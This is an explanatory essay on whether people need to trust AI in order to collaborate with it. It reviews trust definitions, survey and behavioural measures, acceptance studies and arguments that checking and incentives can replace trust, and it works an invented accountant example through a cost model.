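# Is trust necessary for people to collaborate with AI?

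## What trust and collaboration mean, and how they are measured

Researchers study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) in psychology, management studies and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Many of them think people need to trust an AI system before they can work well with it, yet people often use systems that they say they do not fully trust. Trust might be a precondition for working with AI, might only make the work easier, or might mainly change how closely people check what the AI produces. The answer depends on both the evidence and the definitions, because researchers use "trust" and "collaboration" to mean several different things.

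Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot to draft a report for a client. She does not trust it with numbers, so she checks every figure against the ledger and corrects two before sending the report. Most of the sentences are the chatbot's, and the job takes her one hour instead of three. This is collaboration in the ordinary sense, since she works on a task with an AI and uses what it produces. It is harder to say whether she is collaborating without trust. She may trust the chatbot to write clearly and distrust only its figures, or she may not trust it at all and use it because correcting a poor draft is quicker than starting from a blank page.

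### Trust as an attitude and trust as a willingness

The usual definition of trust in AI comes from research on older machines such as autopilots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Both conditions matter because the accountant would not need to trust the AI if she knew in advance which figures were right, or if a wrong figure could do her no harm.

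Lee and See placed this attitude in a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine, such as that it has been right before, shape an attitude towards it. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

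*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a slightly older paper from management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This places trust one step later in Lee and See's sequence, as an intention, meaning a readiness to take a risk but not yet the act of taking it. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation, which they thought possible without trust, and from predictability. In their example, subordinates can predict that a boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, and for that reason they will not risk speaking up. The definition also assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own, which bears on the dispute over whether people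 can trust an AI at all.

By Mayer and colleagues' definition, the accountant does not trust the chatbot's figures, because she refuses to risk using them unchecked. Whether she trusts the chatbot by Lee and See's definition is less clear. She expects it to help her, but only by producing a draft worth correcting, and she has arranged things so that its mistakes can hardly hurt her. If that limited expectation counts as trust, "collaboration needs trust" is close to trivial, since hardly anyone opens a program from which they expect nothing. The claim worth testing is that collaboration needs trust in the fuller sense, where the person stands to lose something if the AI gets it wrong.

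The choice of definition also affects what a survey measures. Suppose a questionnaire asks, "Would you be willing to let the AI manage your savings?" The answer measures trust under Mayer and colleagues' definition, but under Lee and See's it measures an intention that trust may or may not have produced. If a researcher uses this question to measure trust and a similar one to measure willingness to collaborate, the answers will agree partly because the questions are nearly the same. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that experimenters commonly leave the definition of trust out of their protocols, which makes their findings hard to compare.

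### Cognitive and affective trust

In *Trust as a Social Reality*, the sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985) argued that everyday trust mixes reasons and feeling. The cognitive side rests on what a person considers "good reasons", such as a record of competent work, and the emotional side rests on a bond with the other party. In their account, reasons alone are never enough for trust, because at some point the person stops asking for evidence and makes a leap beyond it. Trust without any feeling would be only a calculated risk, and without any reasons it would be blind faith. They also suggested that the more feeling outweighs reasons, the less evidence against the trusted party will harm the relationship.

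A radiologist who has watched a program flag the right scans for a year, and expects it to continue, has cognitive trust in it. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening and finds it warm has affective trust in it, but may not know how often its advice is correct. Affective trust can influence what people say they would use. Scenario experiments in *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?* (Sun and Chen, 2026) measured how willing participants said they were to use a virtual agent. Participants who were lonely because of temporary circumstances were more willing to use an agent that answered naturally than one that answered from a script, which Sun and Chen attributed partly to affective trust. Participants whose loneliness was a lasting trait tended to prefer the scripted agent.

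Much of the measurement of trust goes back to a questionnaire about colleagues. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) asked 194 managers and professionals to rate a particular co-worker on eleven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements covered cognitive trust, for example that the co-worker's track record gives no reason to doubt their competence. The other five covered affective trust, for example that both people would feel a loss if a transfer separated them.

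Statements of that second sort do not carry over easily to software, and researchers have written new ones. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-item scale for the models behind chatbots, tested on 1,000 Americans, about half of whom had used such a model. The users' answers formed two factors, labelled "closeness" (affective) and "reliance" (cognitive, and despite the label an attitude, not an action). Early in the analysis, the two factors correlated at 0.77, and some statistics pointed to a single factor. The paper keeps two, partly because the theory called for two, but the distinction is much less clear in people's answers than in theory.

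Affective trust has also had less attention. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), which introduces a 27-item scale for both affective and cognitive trust, observes that research on trust in AI has mostly concerned reliability and competence. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that cognitive trust matters more when the stakes are high, as with medical AI, and that affective trust matters more when people regularly use a system with human-like features.

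### Reliance, compliance and checking

Reliance means acting on an AI's output or leaving a task to it. Compliance is narrower and means doing what a system recommends or signals, whatever one privately thinks of it. People can do too much or too little of either. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers who study AI advice call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

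Checking means spending effort to verify or watch what the AI does. It changes what a person relies on. Once the accountant has found the chatbot's figure in the ledger, she relies on the ledger rather than the chatbot.

McAllister's survey also covered monitoring. For example, he asked managers whether a colleague's work stayed good only because of their own "diligent monitoring" and whether they kept a backup plan ready. A statistical test could not distinguish their answers from low cognitive trust, and McAllister dropped the monitoring measure from the rest of his study. This is weak evidence that checking is simply the reverse of trust, because the same managers answered both sets of statements, and one of the cognitive-trust statements was itself about whether others would want to monitor the colleague more closely. The test compared two sets of opinions about a colleague, and nobody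 counted how often the managers actually checked.

One statement in De Duro and colleagues' survey was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Its second half was meant to indicate low trust, but people who agreed with the statement tended to score higher on trust. The researchers suspect that respondents reacted only to the opening words. Respondents may just as well have seen no conflict between trusting a tool and keeping the final decision for themselves.

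### What researchers count as collaboration

Stated willingness is the easiest measure of collaboration to collect. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI by questionnaire, with outcomes that included intentions to use an AI, to cooperate with AI teammates and to delegate tasks. *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara, 2023) shows how similar such a measure can be to the measure of trust. The 127 participants watched a video of about two minutes that introduced a fictitious banking assistant. Without ever using it, they then rated the statements "I would trust the AI banking assistant" and "I could imagine using the AI banking assistant in the future" on the same five-point scale.

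Other researchers observe whether people follow an AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision. The *switch fraction* is the share of decisions that participants change after seeing the advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share in which they agree with the AI.

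| | Questionnaire item | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "I would trust the AI banking assistant" (Schreibelmayr and colleagues) | Switch fraction (Raees and Papangelis) |
| What the participant does | Chooses a number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) | Decides, sees the AI's advice, keeps or changes the decision |
| What the researcher obtains | A rating of an attitude | A percentage of changed decisions |

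Suppose a participant judges 20 cases before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI gives the same answer as she did in 12 of them. In five of the other eight, she switches to the AI's answer. Her agreement fraction is 17 out of 20, or 85%, which looks like heavy reliance even though she reached 12 of those answers on her own. Her switch fraction is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Neither number shows whether the AI was right or why she switched. She may have accepted the AI's answer all five times without checking, or looked up the answer each time and found that the AI was right. To tell these apart, an experimenter also has to record whether she checked.

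Some studies look at coarser acts. In research on automation, reliance often means switching a system on or off. Lee and See adopt this simplification but note that real reliance comes in degrees. Delegation means handing over a whole task. In economic games, researchers look for cooperation, which means choosing the option that benefits both sides even though one could gain by exploiting the other. A player who cooperates can lose out if the other side does not, and so is vulnerable in the way that definitions of trust require. Participants in advice experiments may be much less vulnerable. In about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers acknowledged the limits of giving lay participants tasks that had little to do with their expertise or with anything they stood to lose.

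Since trust is an attitude, none of these acts measures it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, make this point about studies that record only reliance, and cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. They tested the most popular questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated what they saw. The questionnaire has seven positively worded statements and five negatively worded ones, and its designers had treated all twelve as a single scale from distrust to trust. The answers fitted two separate factors better. Positive and negative wording can produce such a split by itself, so the result doesn't prove that trust and distrust are different states of mind, but it makes a single averaged score risky to interpret. The accountant, who likes the chatbot's prose and suspects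 its figures, might score high on both factors and get an average near the middle.

### Necessary conditions and correlations

A condition is necessary if an outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if it always brings the outcome about. Holding a raffle ticket is necessary for winning, because nobody wins without one, but it is not sufficient, because most ticket-holders lose. Buying every ticket would be sufficient but not necessary, because a single ticket can win.

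If trust is necessary for collaboration with AI, nobody collaborates with an AI they do not trust, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. Clear counterexamples are hard to find because trust comes in degrees. A person who circles 2 on a five-point scale reports little trust, but still some. If she still uses the AI, she refutes the claim that collaboration requires a 3, but not the claim that it requires more than a 1. The kind of collaboration also matters, since trust could be necessary for leaving an AI alone with a task but not for using a draft that one intends to check.

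Most studies report a correlation instead of looking for such cases. A correlation (*r*) is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together in a straight line, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of variance, the spread in people's scores, that the two measures have in common. In De Duro and colleagues' data, closeness and reliance have a correlation of 0.77, so they share about 60% of their variance, compared with 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

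## The case that trust is a precondition

The case for trust as a precondition starts from how little of an AI's work a person can check. The accountant who asked a chatbot for a report could check it easily, because her ledger already held the right figures. Suppose she gives an AI 600 invoices to sort into tax categories. Sorting them herself would take three minutes each, or 30 hours. Checking the AI's choices would take two minutes each, or 20 hours, so the AI would save her only a third of the time if she checked everything. If she checks 60 invoices and finds no mistakes, the other 540 are still unchecked, and any mistakes in them could lead her client to pay the wrong tax.

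### The argument from vulnerability and limited checking

Anyone who works with an AI is exposed to its errors and cannot foresee all of them. Checking the output reduces this exposure, but it takes time and skill, and checking everything can take nearly as much effort as doing the work oneself. Some of the output therefore goes unchecked. People will use that part only if they expect it to be good enough. Otherwise, they will do the work some other way. This expectation is trust in Lee and See's sense.

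Even if the accountant checks a sample, she still has to trust the invoices she has not seen. Sixty correct invoices give her a good reason to expect the other 540 to be right, so her trust is cognitive and well founded.

Lee and See wrote that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They thought trust mattered more where machines are too complex for their operators to understand fully than in stable workplaces with fixed procedures. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that when people have little hope of understanding how a system reached a recommendation, their level of trust often guides whether they use it. They add that trust in human teams limits the need for "time-consuming control and monitoring efforts". The argument is stronger when the other party could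 gain by betraying that trust, as in some economic games.

The easiest step to dispute is the assumption that only trust could make the accountant use the unchecked invoices. She might also use them because her employer insists, or because someone else would pay for the mistakes.

### Rejected machines and human-AI teams

If trust is a precondition for collaboration, we should expect people who lack it to turn down machines that could have helped them. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers are an example. However, workplace cases rarely show the effect of trust alone, because operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they use a machine.

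Laboratory evidence looked clearer. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported that operators of a simulated plant used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as failed because the new data did not fit the original pattern. This single failure weakens the evidence from one of the experiments Lee and See relied on, but it does not show that distrust has no effect on use.

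McGrath and colleagues call trust "essential to creating and maintaining" a closer kind of collaborative relationship, in which a person and an AI depend on each other to reach a shared goal and respond to each other over time. One of their examples is watching for anomalies in radio telescope data. The AI might alert a human colleague to a reading it cannot identify, and the colleague would then act on the alert or give the AI feedback.

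McGrath and colleagues' framework, CHAI-T, treats work with an AI as a series of rounds. The qualities of the person, the AI and the setting shape trust, trust affects the outcome of the round, and that outcome affects trust during the next round. In early rounds, the outcome that matters is collaboration itself, meaning that the person gives the AI some control, is willing to rely on it and avoids unnecessary checking. Later, the team's performance matters more. In their view, trust is at its best level when people's expectations match what the AI can actually do, because too much trust leads to over-reliance and too little leads to disuse.

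CHAI-T is a theoretical proposal that draws on research about both human teams and machines, and McGrath and colleagues caution that the ways people work together may not carry over to teams with an AI. They also suggest that close checking may help build trust early on and become less necessary later. This fits poorly with the idea that trust has to come first, because the person would already be working with the AI, and checking it closely, before she trusted it very much.

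### Trust and the intention to use AI

Many of the numbers cited for this view come from research on technology acceptance, the study of why people intend to use a new technology. The classic model, from 1989, has two main factors: how useful people find the technology and how easy they find it to use. Later researchers added trust.

*Trust and AI weight* (2025), which describes trust as the basis for collaboration between humans and AI, reports two surveys of business students in China, more than half of them managers. The 111 participants in the first survey read about a company that introduces an AI agent to help choose new employees. They rated their trust in AI and their willingness to collaborate with it, then used a slider to show how much weight the AI should have in the decision, giving it 42% on average. Trust and stated willingness correlated at 0.68 in this survey and at 0.69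 in the second, in which 210 participants read about performance reviews.

These correlations are high, but the questions overlap. One of the three trust questions was how likely participants were to accept advice from AI when making decisions, and the willingness statements were about plans to collaborate with AI on decisions. The first survey also probably included very few people without trust. Trust averaged 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.77, so someone who gave the lowest answer to every trust question would have been four standard deviations below the average. People with more trust were more willing to collaborate, but this is weak evidence of what people with no trust would do.

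Cicin and Gürkan (2026), in *How physicians embrace AI*, call trust a "necessary bridge" between physicians' perceptions of AI and their intention to use it. They surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye in 2023, 71% of whom reported that their institutions did not use AI. For each factor, they estimated how many standard deviations intention rises when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. This path coefficient (β) was 0.141 for trust, 0.284 for usefulness, and 0.537 for the physicians' general attitude towards using AI.

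The metaphor of a bridge does not fit these results well. If physicians' views of usefulness affected their intentions only through trust, there would be no direct path from usefulness to intention. The direct path was 0.284, and the path through trust was only 0.024, about 8% of the total. Cicin and Gürkan acknowledge that physicians who find an AI very useful and easy to use may decide to adopt it without trusting it first. Some trust may still be necessary, since every physician who intended to use AI may have had at least a little trust in it.

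Other studies found stronger links. Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?*, asked 632 people in China to imagine a near future in which AI agents help with almost everything. Overall trust predicted stated acceptance with a coefficient of 0.543, compared with 0.205 for cognitive trust and 0.149 for affective trust. In their model, both kinds of trust also raise overall trust. Including these indirect effects brings the totals to about 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.34 for affective trust, so the two mattered almost equally.

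*Supporting creative agency*, a study of generative AI in art education, found that trust had the strongest direct link to students' intention to use the technology (path coefficient 0.425), but was "not the sole pathway". Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted intention, so the link is not limited to one survey. Its size is less certain, because a path coefficient depends on which other factors the researchers include.

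A factor can strongly predict an outcome without being necessary for it. In *AI in enterprise management*, Maldonado-Canca, Cabrera-Sánchez and Casado-Molina surveyed 252 Spanish chief executives with no experience of AI. They tested which factors raised the intention to buy AI and, separately, which were necessary for a high intention. Security was one of the two strongest drivers, but they found only perceived value and a good fit with the organisation to be necessary. Trust was not one of the five factors they tested. Acceptance surveys usually test only which factors raise intention, and they measure stated willingness, not behaviour.

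### A new AI teammate

Perhaps collaboration needs only cognitive trust. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, ran an online experiment with 127 people, about three-quarters of them students. Participants imagined being the marketing expert in a five-member team organising a book release and an author's tour. After some weeks of good work, the team's data analyst moved to another project and "Dawn" took over. Everyone read essentially the same portfolio of Dawn's strengths, but 59 participants read that Dawn was an AI and the other 68 read that Dawn was human.

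Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. Perceived trustworthiness covered their judgement of Dawn's ability, integrity and goodwill.

| Average rating | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The differences in trustworthiness and affective trust were statistically significant, but the difference in cognitive trust was not. Georganta and Ulfert also measured what they called trust behaviours by asking participants to choose how the team should proceed in two imagined situations. For example, leaving a supervisor to distribute the tasks counted as low trust, while having the team decide together counted as high trust. The choices did not differ between the two groups.

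Participants felt less of a bond with the AI than with the human, but they thought it was about as competent and made similar choices. This is what one would expect if collaboration depends on cognitive trust. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a rational assessment of competence may have shaped the choices more than feelings did.

The scenario limits what this result can show. Nobody worked with Dawn, saw an analysis that might be wrong or had anything to lose, so participants only imagined the uncertainty and vulnerability that make trust matter. Georganta and Ulfert say that the choices reflect intentions. Dawn's portfolio also included an award and glowing feedback, and no group read about an incompetent Dawn, so the experiment could not show what happens when cognitive trust is low.

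The measure of behaviour also has problems. It ran from 0 to 4 and averaged only 0.58, so participants mostly chose the low-trust options whichever teammate they had. The options concerned how the whole team should work, so a participant could choose one for reasons unrelated to Dawn. Participants with more cognitive trust did not make more trusting choices (the correlation was -0.07), which fits poorly with the idea that their choices depended on it.

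### Starting, lasting and going well

Researchers who call trust essential often combine several claims: that people need it to start collaborating with an AI, to continue, or to collaborate well. McGrath and colleagues' phrase "creating and maintaining" covers starting and continuing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes trust as "a central determinant of adoption and effective use", which covers starting and collaborating well. Each claim needs its own test, because a person can start working with an AI and soon give up, or work with it for years but do it badly.

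The strongest claim is that nobody starts working with an AI without trusting it. The acceptance surveys are mainly relevant to this claim. A person who has something to lose and reports no trust in an AI, but takes on a task with it anyway, would refute it. Her case would be more convincing if she also said she expected poor work from the AI, because someone who gives a low trust rating may still have a little trust. Cicin and Gürkan also note that in hierarchical health systems, decisions about technology often come from outside, which may make a physician's own trust less important. A physician who has to use a system she considers unreliable is a counterexample to the claim as worded, so its defenders would have to restrict it to voluntary use.

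A more cautious claim is that no collaboration lasts without trust. People may try an AI out of curiosity, but unless they come to trust it, they will tire of checking everything and stop. This claim fits CHAI-T's picture of early checking better than the first one does. The evidence against it would be people who keep working with an AI for months, though they are free to stop, and whose trust is at the bottom of the scale every time it is measured. A one-time survey cannot identify such people. The accountant could be one of them, since she saves ten hours on every batch of 600 invoices even if she checks them all and never comes to trust the AI.

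Finally, trust may be necessary only for collaboration to go well. Georganta and Ulfert, for example, associate low trust with poor decisions and limited information sharing. People who work with AI they distrust don't refute this claim if they do worse than they would have with trust. They would refute it only if they were as accurate and as fast, counting the time they spend checking, as people whose trust fits what the AI can do. Comparing them with the most trusting users would be too easy a test, because people who trust an AI too much miss its errors.

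The result would also depend on what counts as going well. An accountant who checks all 600 invoices spends 20 hours and will probably catch more errors than one who checks 60 in two hours. Whether the extra 18 hours are worth it depends on how many invoices the AI miscategorized and what each mistake costs the client.

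## The case that incentives and checking can replace trust

The accountant who checks all 600 invoices gets useful work from an AI without trusting it. Employers similarly supervise their staff, and firms sign contracts with suppliers they suspect of cutting corners. Social scientists have long argued about whether such arrangements make trust unnecessary. Most of them were writing about people and institutions, and only some of what they describe applies to AI.

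### Cooperation between people who do not trust each other

Mayer and colleagues held that trust "is not a necessary condition for cooperation to occur". By cooperation they meant ordinary working together, which is closer to collaboration with an AI than to a move in an economic game. Working with someone does not always involve risk, and without risk a person does not need trust, which they defined as a willingness to be vulnerable. In their example, an employee works with a colleague and appears to trust him, but she is relying on a powerful manager who would punish him for anything that damaged her interests.

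They name three situations in which people can cooperate without trust: when some outside control will punish deceit, when nothing important is at stake, and when the other party's motives clearly lead him to do what they want. They also mention people who cooperate because they have no alternative. This case is different because such people may be very vulnerable, like the physician who has to use a system she considers unreliable.

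Cook, Hardin and Levi make a similar claim about whole societies in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005). They understand trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that one party trusts another when it believes the other has an incentive to act in its interest or to take its interests to heart. On this view, a customer trusts a garage if she thinks the owner will repair her car properly so that she comes back next year.

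This definition conflicts with that of Mayer and colleagues, who call it cooperation without trust when the other party's motives lead him to do what one wants. Believing that he has such motives is roughly what Cook and colleagues mean by trust. Suppose a customer expects accurate answers from an AI company because it makes money only if its product is accurate. Cook and colleagues would say that the customer trusts the company, while Mayer and colleagues would say that he merely predicts its behaviour. Under both definitions, supervision is a substitute for trust.

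Cook and colleagues describe several substitutes for trust. People in small communities keep agreements to protect their reputations. Courts enforce contracts, so business partners can trade without trusting each other. An employer who monitors an employee's work can give that employee great responsibility. Cook and colleagues argue that distrust can even help, because it gives people a reason to build institutions that reduce their risks. Their example is the founders of the United States, who created checks and balances because they distrusted government.

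Cook, Levi and Hardin (2009), in *Whom Can We Trust?*, add the case of the Maghribi traders, who did business over long distances in the Middle Ages. Because the trade was profitable, they had good reason to develop rules for dealing with each other. A trader who cheated was likely to lose status and friends as well as income. Modern states protect people more generally. When the law covers some of the damage from a broken agreement, strangers can begin with small risks and learn about each other.

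A chatbot has no friends or income to lose. The company that sells it does have income to lose, so reputation and contracts can still give it a reason to prevent errors, but only as far as it can control its system. Supervision carries over more directly from people to AI. An accountant can check a chatbot's figure against her ledger, whether the chatbot got it wrong because of a flaw in its training or because its maker cut costs.

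### Repeated dealings

Cooperation is harder to explain when each side could gain by exploiting the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might receive 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does.

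Repeating the game changes this. Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of strategies for the repeated game, and a simple one, tit-for-tat, won both. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) describes a tit-for-tat player as cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Against such a player, someone who always defects receives 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Someone who always cooperates receives 1 in every round, so she does better if she expects more than two rounds.

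To cooperate, each player has to expect more rounds and know what the other did in the last one, but doesn't have to think well of the other's character. Players in Axelrod's tournaments got this knowledge automatically, while the accountant has to spend two minutes on each invoice to get it.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta was more cautious about doing without trust. In "Can We Trust Trust?", the closing chapter of his *Trust* (1988), he defined trusting someone as thinking they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. By this definition, people who choose to cooperate have nearly always trusted, because they must have thought this likely enough. Mayer and colleagues object that this leaves the difference between trust and cooperation unclear. Gambetta's account also makes "cooperation needs trust" almost true by definition,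 so no experiment could tell us much about it.

Gambetta also cautioned that coercion could defeat itself, because it may enforce cooperation in particular acts while making betrayal more likely in others. Trust can have the opposite effect. Allegra Laboratory's *Trust*, an essay on an anthropology website, quotes his remark that conceding trust "can generate the very behaviour which might logically seem to be its precondition". An employee may work harder because her manager has stopped checking her work, but it is less obvious why an AI system would become more accurate because its user had stopped checking its output.

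### Objections to doing without trust

Some critics say that encapsulated interest leaves out what makes trust special. Woodruff (2008), reviewing *Cooperation Without Trust?*, complained that the book treats even trust as a product of "rational, materialist calculations" and asked whether incentives can "truly whisper to the heart". The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued that trust based on encapsulated interest is ultimately no different from knowledge and power. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who discusses this argument in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks it oversimplifies considerably.

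These critics may be right about what "trust" means, but that would not show that cooperation needs it. If a belief about someone's incentives is not trust, then the customer who goes back to the garage because its owner wants her business is also cooperating without trust. Under the critics' definition, Cook and colleagues would have more examples of cooperation without trust.

A more serious objection is that such cooperation may not last without trust. In a chapter of *Whom Can We Trust?*, James Walker and Elinor Ostrom review experiments on shared resources and conclude that sustainable cooperation must rest on trust and reciprocity. They also warn that incentives created by governments or markets can sometimes hinder the growth of trust. In *Trust but Verify*, a review of a book of studies on cooperation, Mignot (2022) notes that trust itself may emerge from repeated dealings, networks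 and institutions. If so, people may start cooperating because of incentives and continue because of trust, which resembles the claim that no collaboration with an AI lasts without trust.

Another objection is that institutions only move trust elsewhere. Someone who signs a contract with a supplier she distrusts still needs courts that work. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further and held that every transaction contains an element of trust. Cook, Levi and Hardin partly agree. They write that people cooperate more with a state when they are confident that it enforces its laws fairly, and that distrust of government well beyond healthy scepticism can undermine the institutions meant to make trust unnecessary.

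Not all of this relocated trust is trust in the fuller sense. Mayer and colleagues cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. In his example, people who leave home every morning without a weapon, and never consider taking one, have confidence. They trust only if they recognize that others might disappoint them and go ahead anyway. Most people probably depend on courts and bank records out of confidence, without thinking about it.

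The objection does show that something has to be dependable, but it need not be the partner. The accountant can rely on her ledger. She gains less if her only check is a second AI system, because she would then have to trust that system instead of the first, and both might make the same mistake.

### What checking costs: an illustration

Whether checking can replace trust depends on how much effort it takes. In an invented example, a correct AI output is worth 10 to its user, and an error she misses is worth -40. Checking an output catches every error but takes effort worth 3. An output in which she finds an error is worth 0, and doing the job alone is worth 2.

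Suppose she expects 20% of the outputs to be wrong. If she uses them unchecked, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 per output. If she checks them, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. Checking is her best option, followed by working alone and then unchecked use. If she expects only 5% to be wrong, checked use yields 6.5 and unchecked use yields 7.5, so she stops checking. She uses the AI in both cases, and her trust affects only whether she checks its outputs.

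Now suppose a check costs 8, perhaps because she has to redo most of the work to find an error. If she expects a 20% error rate, using the AI yields 0 whether or not she checks its output, so she is better off working alone. If she expects 5%, using it without checking still yields 7.5. She will now use the AI only if she trusts it enough to leave its output unchecked.

| Errors she expects | Cost of a check | Checked use | Unchecked use | Working alone | Her best choice |
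|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Use and check |
| 5% | 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2 | Use unchecked |
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Work alone |
| 5% | 8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2 | Use unchecked |

Her trust here is the expectation that the AI will make few errors when an error could hurt her. This is cognitive trust, and the example leaves out affective trust. It also assumes that she cares only about the average result, whereas a more cautious person would check more often.

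Economists have studied the same choice in dealings between people. The sociologist James Coleman proposed that a person will trust another if the probability of good behaviour times the gain exceeds the probability of bad behaviour times the loss. At 20% expected errors, the two sides are equal (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40 = 8), so the rule gives no reason to trust the AI. Models of this kind consider only whether to trust. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) points out other options, such as insurance or sanctions, and models an employer who monitors a worker he does not trust instead of giving up on him. The person in the example likewise monitors the AI and earns 5, whereas under Coleman's rule alone she would have gone back to working by herself.

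In James's model, monitoring also changes how people behave, because the employer can dismiss a worker without pay if she catches him shirking. A worker she monitors is therefore more likely to do the job than one she trusts. Checking an AI's draft catches errors but doesn't prevent them, unless someone uses the results to improve the system. So, other things being equal, an employer gets more from each check on a person than the accountant gets from each check on a chatbot.

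### When checking can take the place of trust

The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *V* be the value of a correct output, *L* the loss from an unnoticed error, *c* the cost of a check, *A* the value of working alone and *e* the share of errors the person expects. Three comparisons settle what she should do:

- Checking beats not checking if *eL* > *c*.
- Checked use beats working alone if (1 − *e*)*V* − *c* > *A*.
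- Unchecked use beats working alone if (1 − *e*)*V* − *eL* > *A*.

When a check costs 3, she should use the AI unchecked if she expects fewer than 7.5% errors, check its work if she expects between 7.5% and 50%, and work alone if she expects more. When a check costs 8, even an AI that never made a mistake would leave her with only 10 − 8 = 2 after checking, no more than she gets alone. She should then use it unchecked if she expects fewer than 16% errors and otherwise not at all. Once a check costs more than 6.4, or *L*(*V* − *A*)/(*V* + *L*) in general, checking is never her best choice, and whether she collaborates depends on trust.

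Even when checking is easy, a user must at least expect the AI to be worth the trouble. She can expect many errors and still use it, but if she expects 60% errors, she will work alone even though a check costs only 3, because she would spend too much time finding bad outputs.

Incentives change the other quantities. If the supplier covers most of the damage, so that the user loses 5 instead of 40 from an unnoticed error, unchecked use at 20% errors yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. With little to lose, she has little reason to check and little need to trust. A supplier that fears for its reputation may also reduce the error rate. An employer can penalize refusing to use the AI. Suppose the penalty lowers the value of working alone from 2 to −1. Even if checking reduces her payoff by 8 and she expects 20% errors, using the AI yields 0 and is now the better choice. An observer who saw her collaborate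 might wrongly conclude that she trusts the AI.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that checking catches every error. If each check reduces her payoff by 3 but catches only half of the errors, then at a 20% error rate one output in ten contains an error she misses. Checked use then yields 8 − 3 − 0.1 × 40 = 1, which is less than she gets alone. An accountant with a ledger can check a simple figure almost perfectly, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually cannot check the answer that well, however much time he spends.

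Trust can also be mistaken. Suppose the person expects 5% errors and the true rate is 20%. She uses the AI unchecked and averages 0, when she could have had 2 by working alone. When checking takes a lot of effort, she will not use the AI unless she trusts it, but trusting it does not mean she will do well.

Some philosophers define trust partly by how little a person checks. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, treat trust in both people and artificial agents as reliance with little monitoring, so the less a person is disposed to monitor another, the more she trusts. They cite Annette Baier, for whom trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". By their definition, an accountant who checks 60 of 600 invoices processed by an AI trusts it more than one who checks 300, though both may rely on it for the whole batch.

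Defining trust as less checking fits the view that trust governs how people collaborate with AI, not whether they do. It also makes part of that view true by definition, because checking less then counts as trusting more. If trust is instead an attitude, as Lee and See define it, people who trust an AI more may or may not check it less, and finding out requires studies that measure both.

### Trust as a strategy in repeated games

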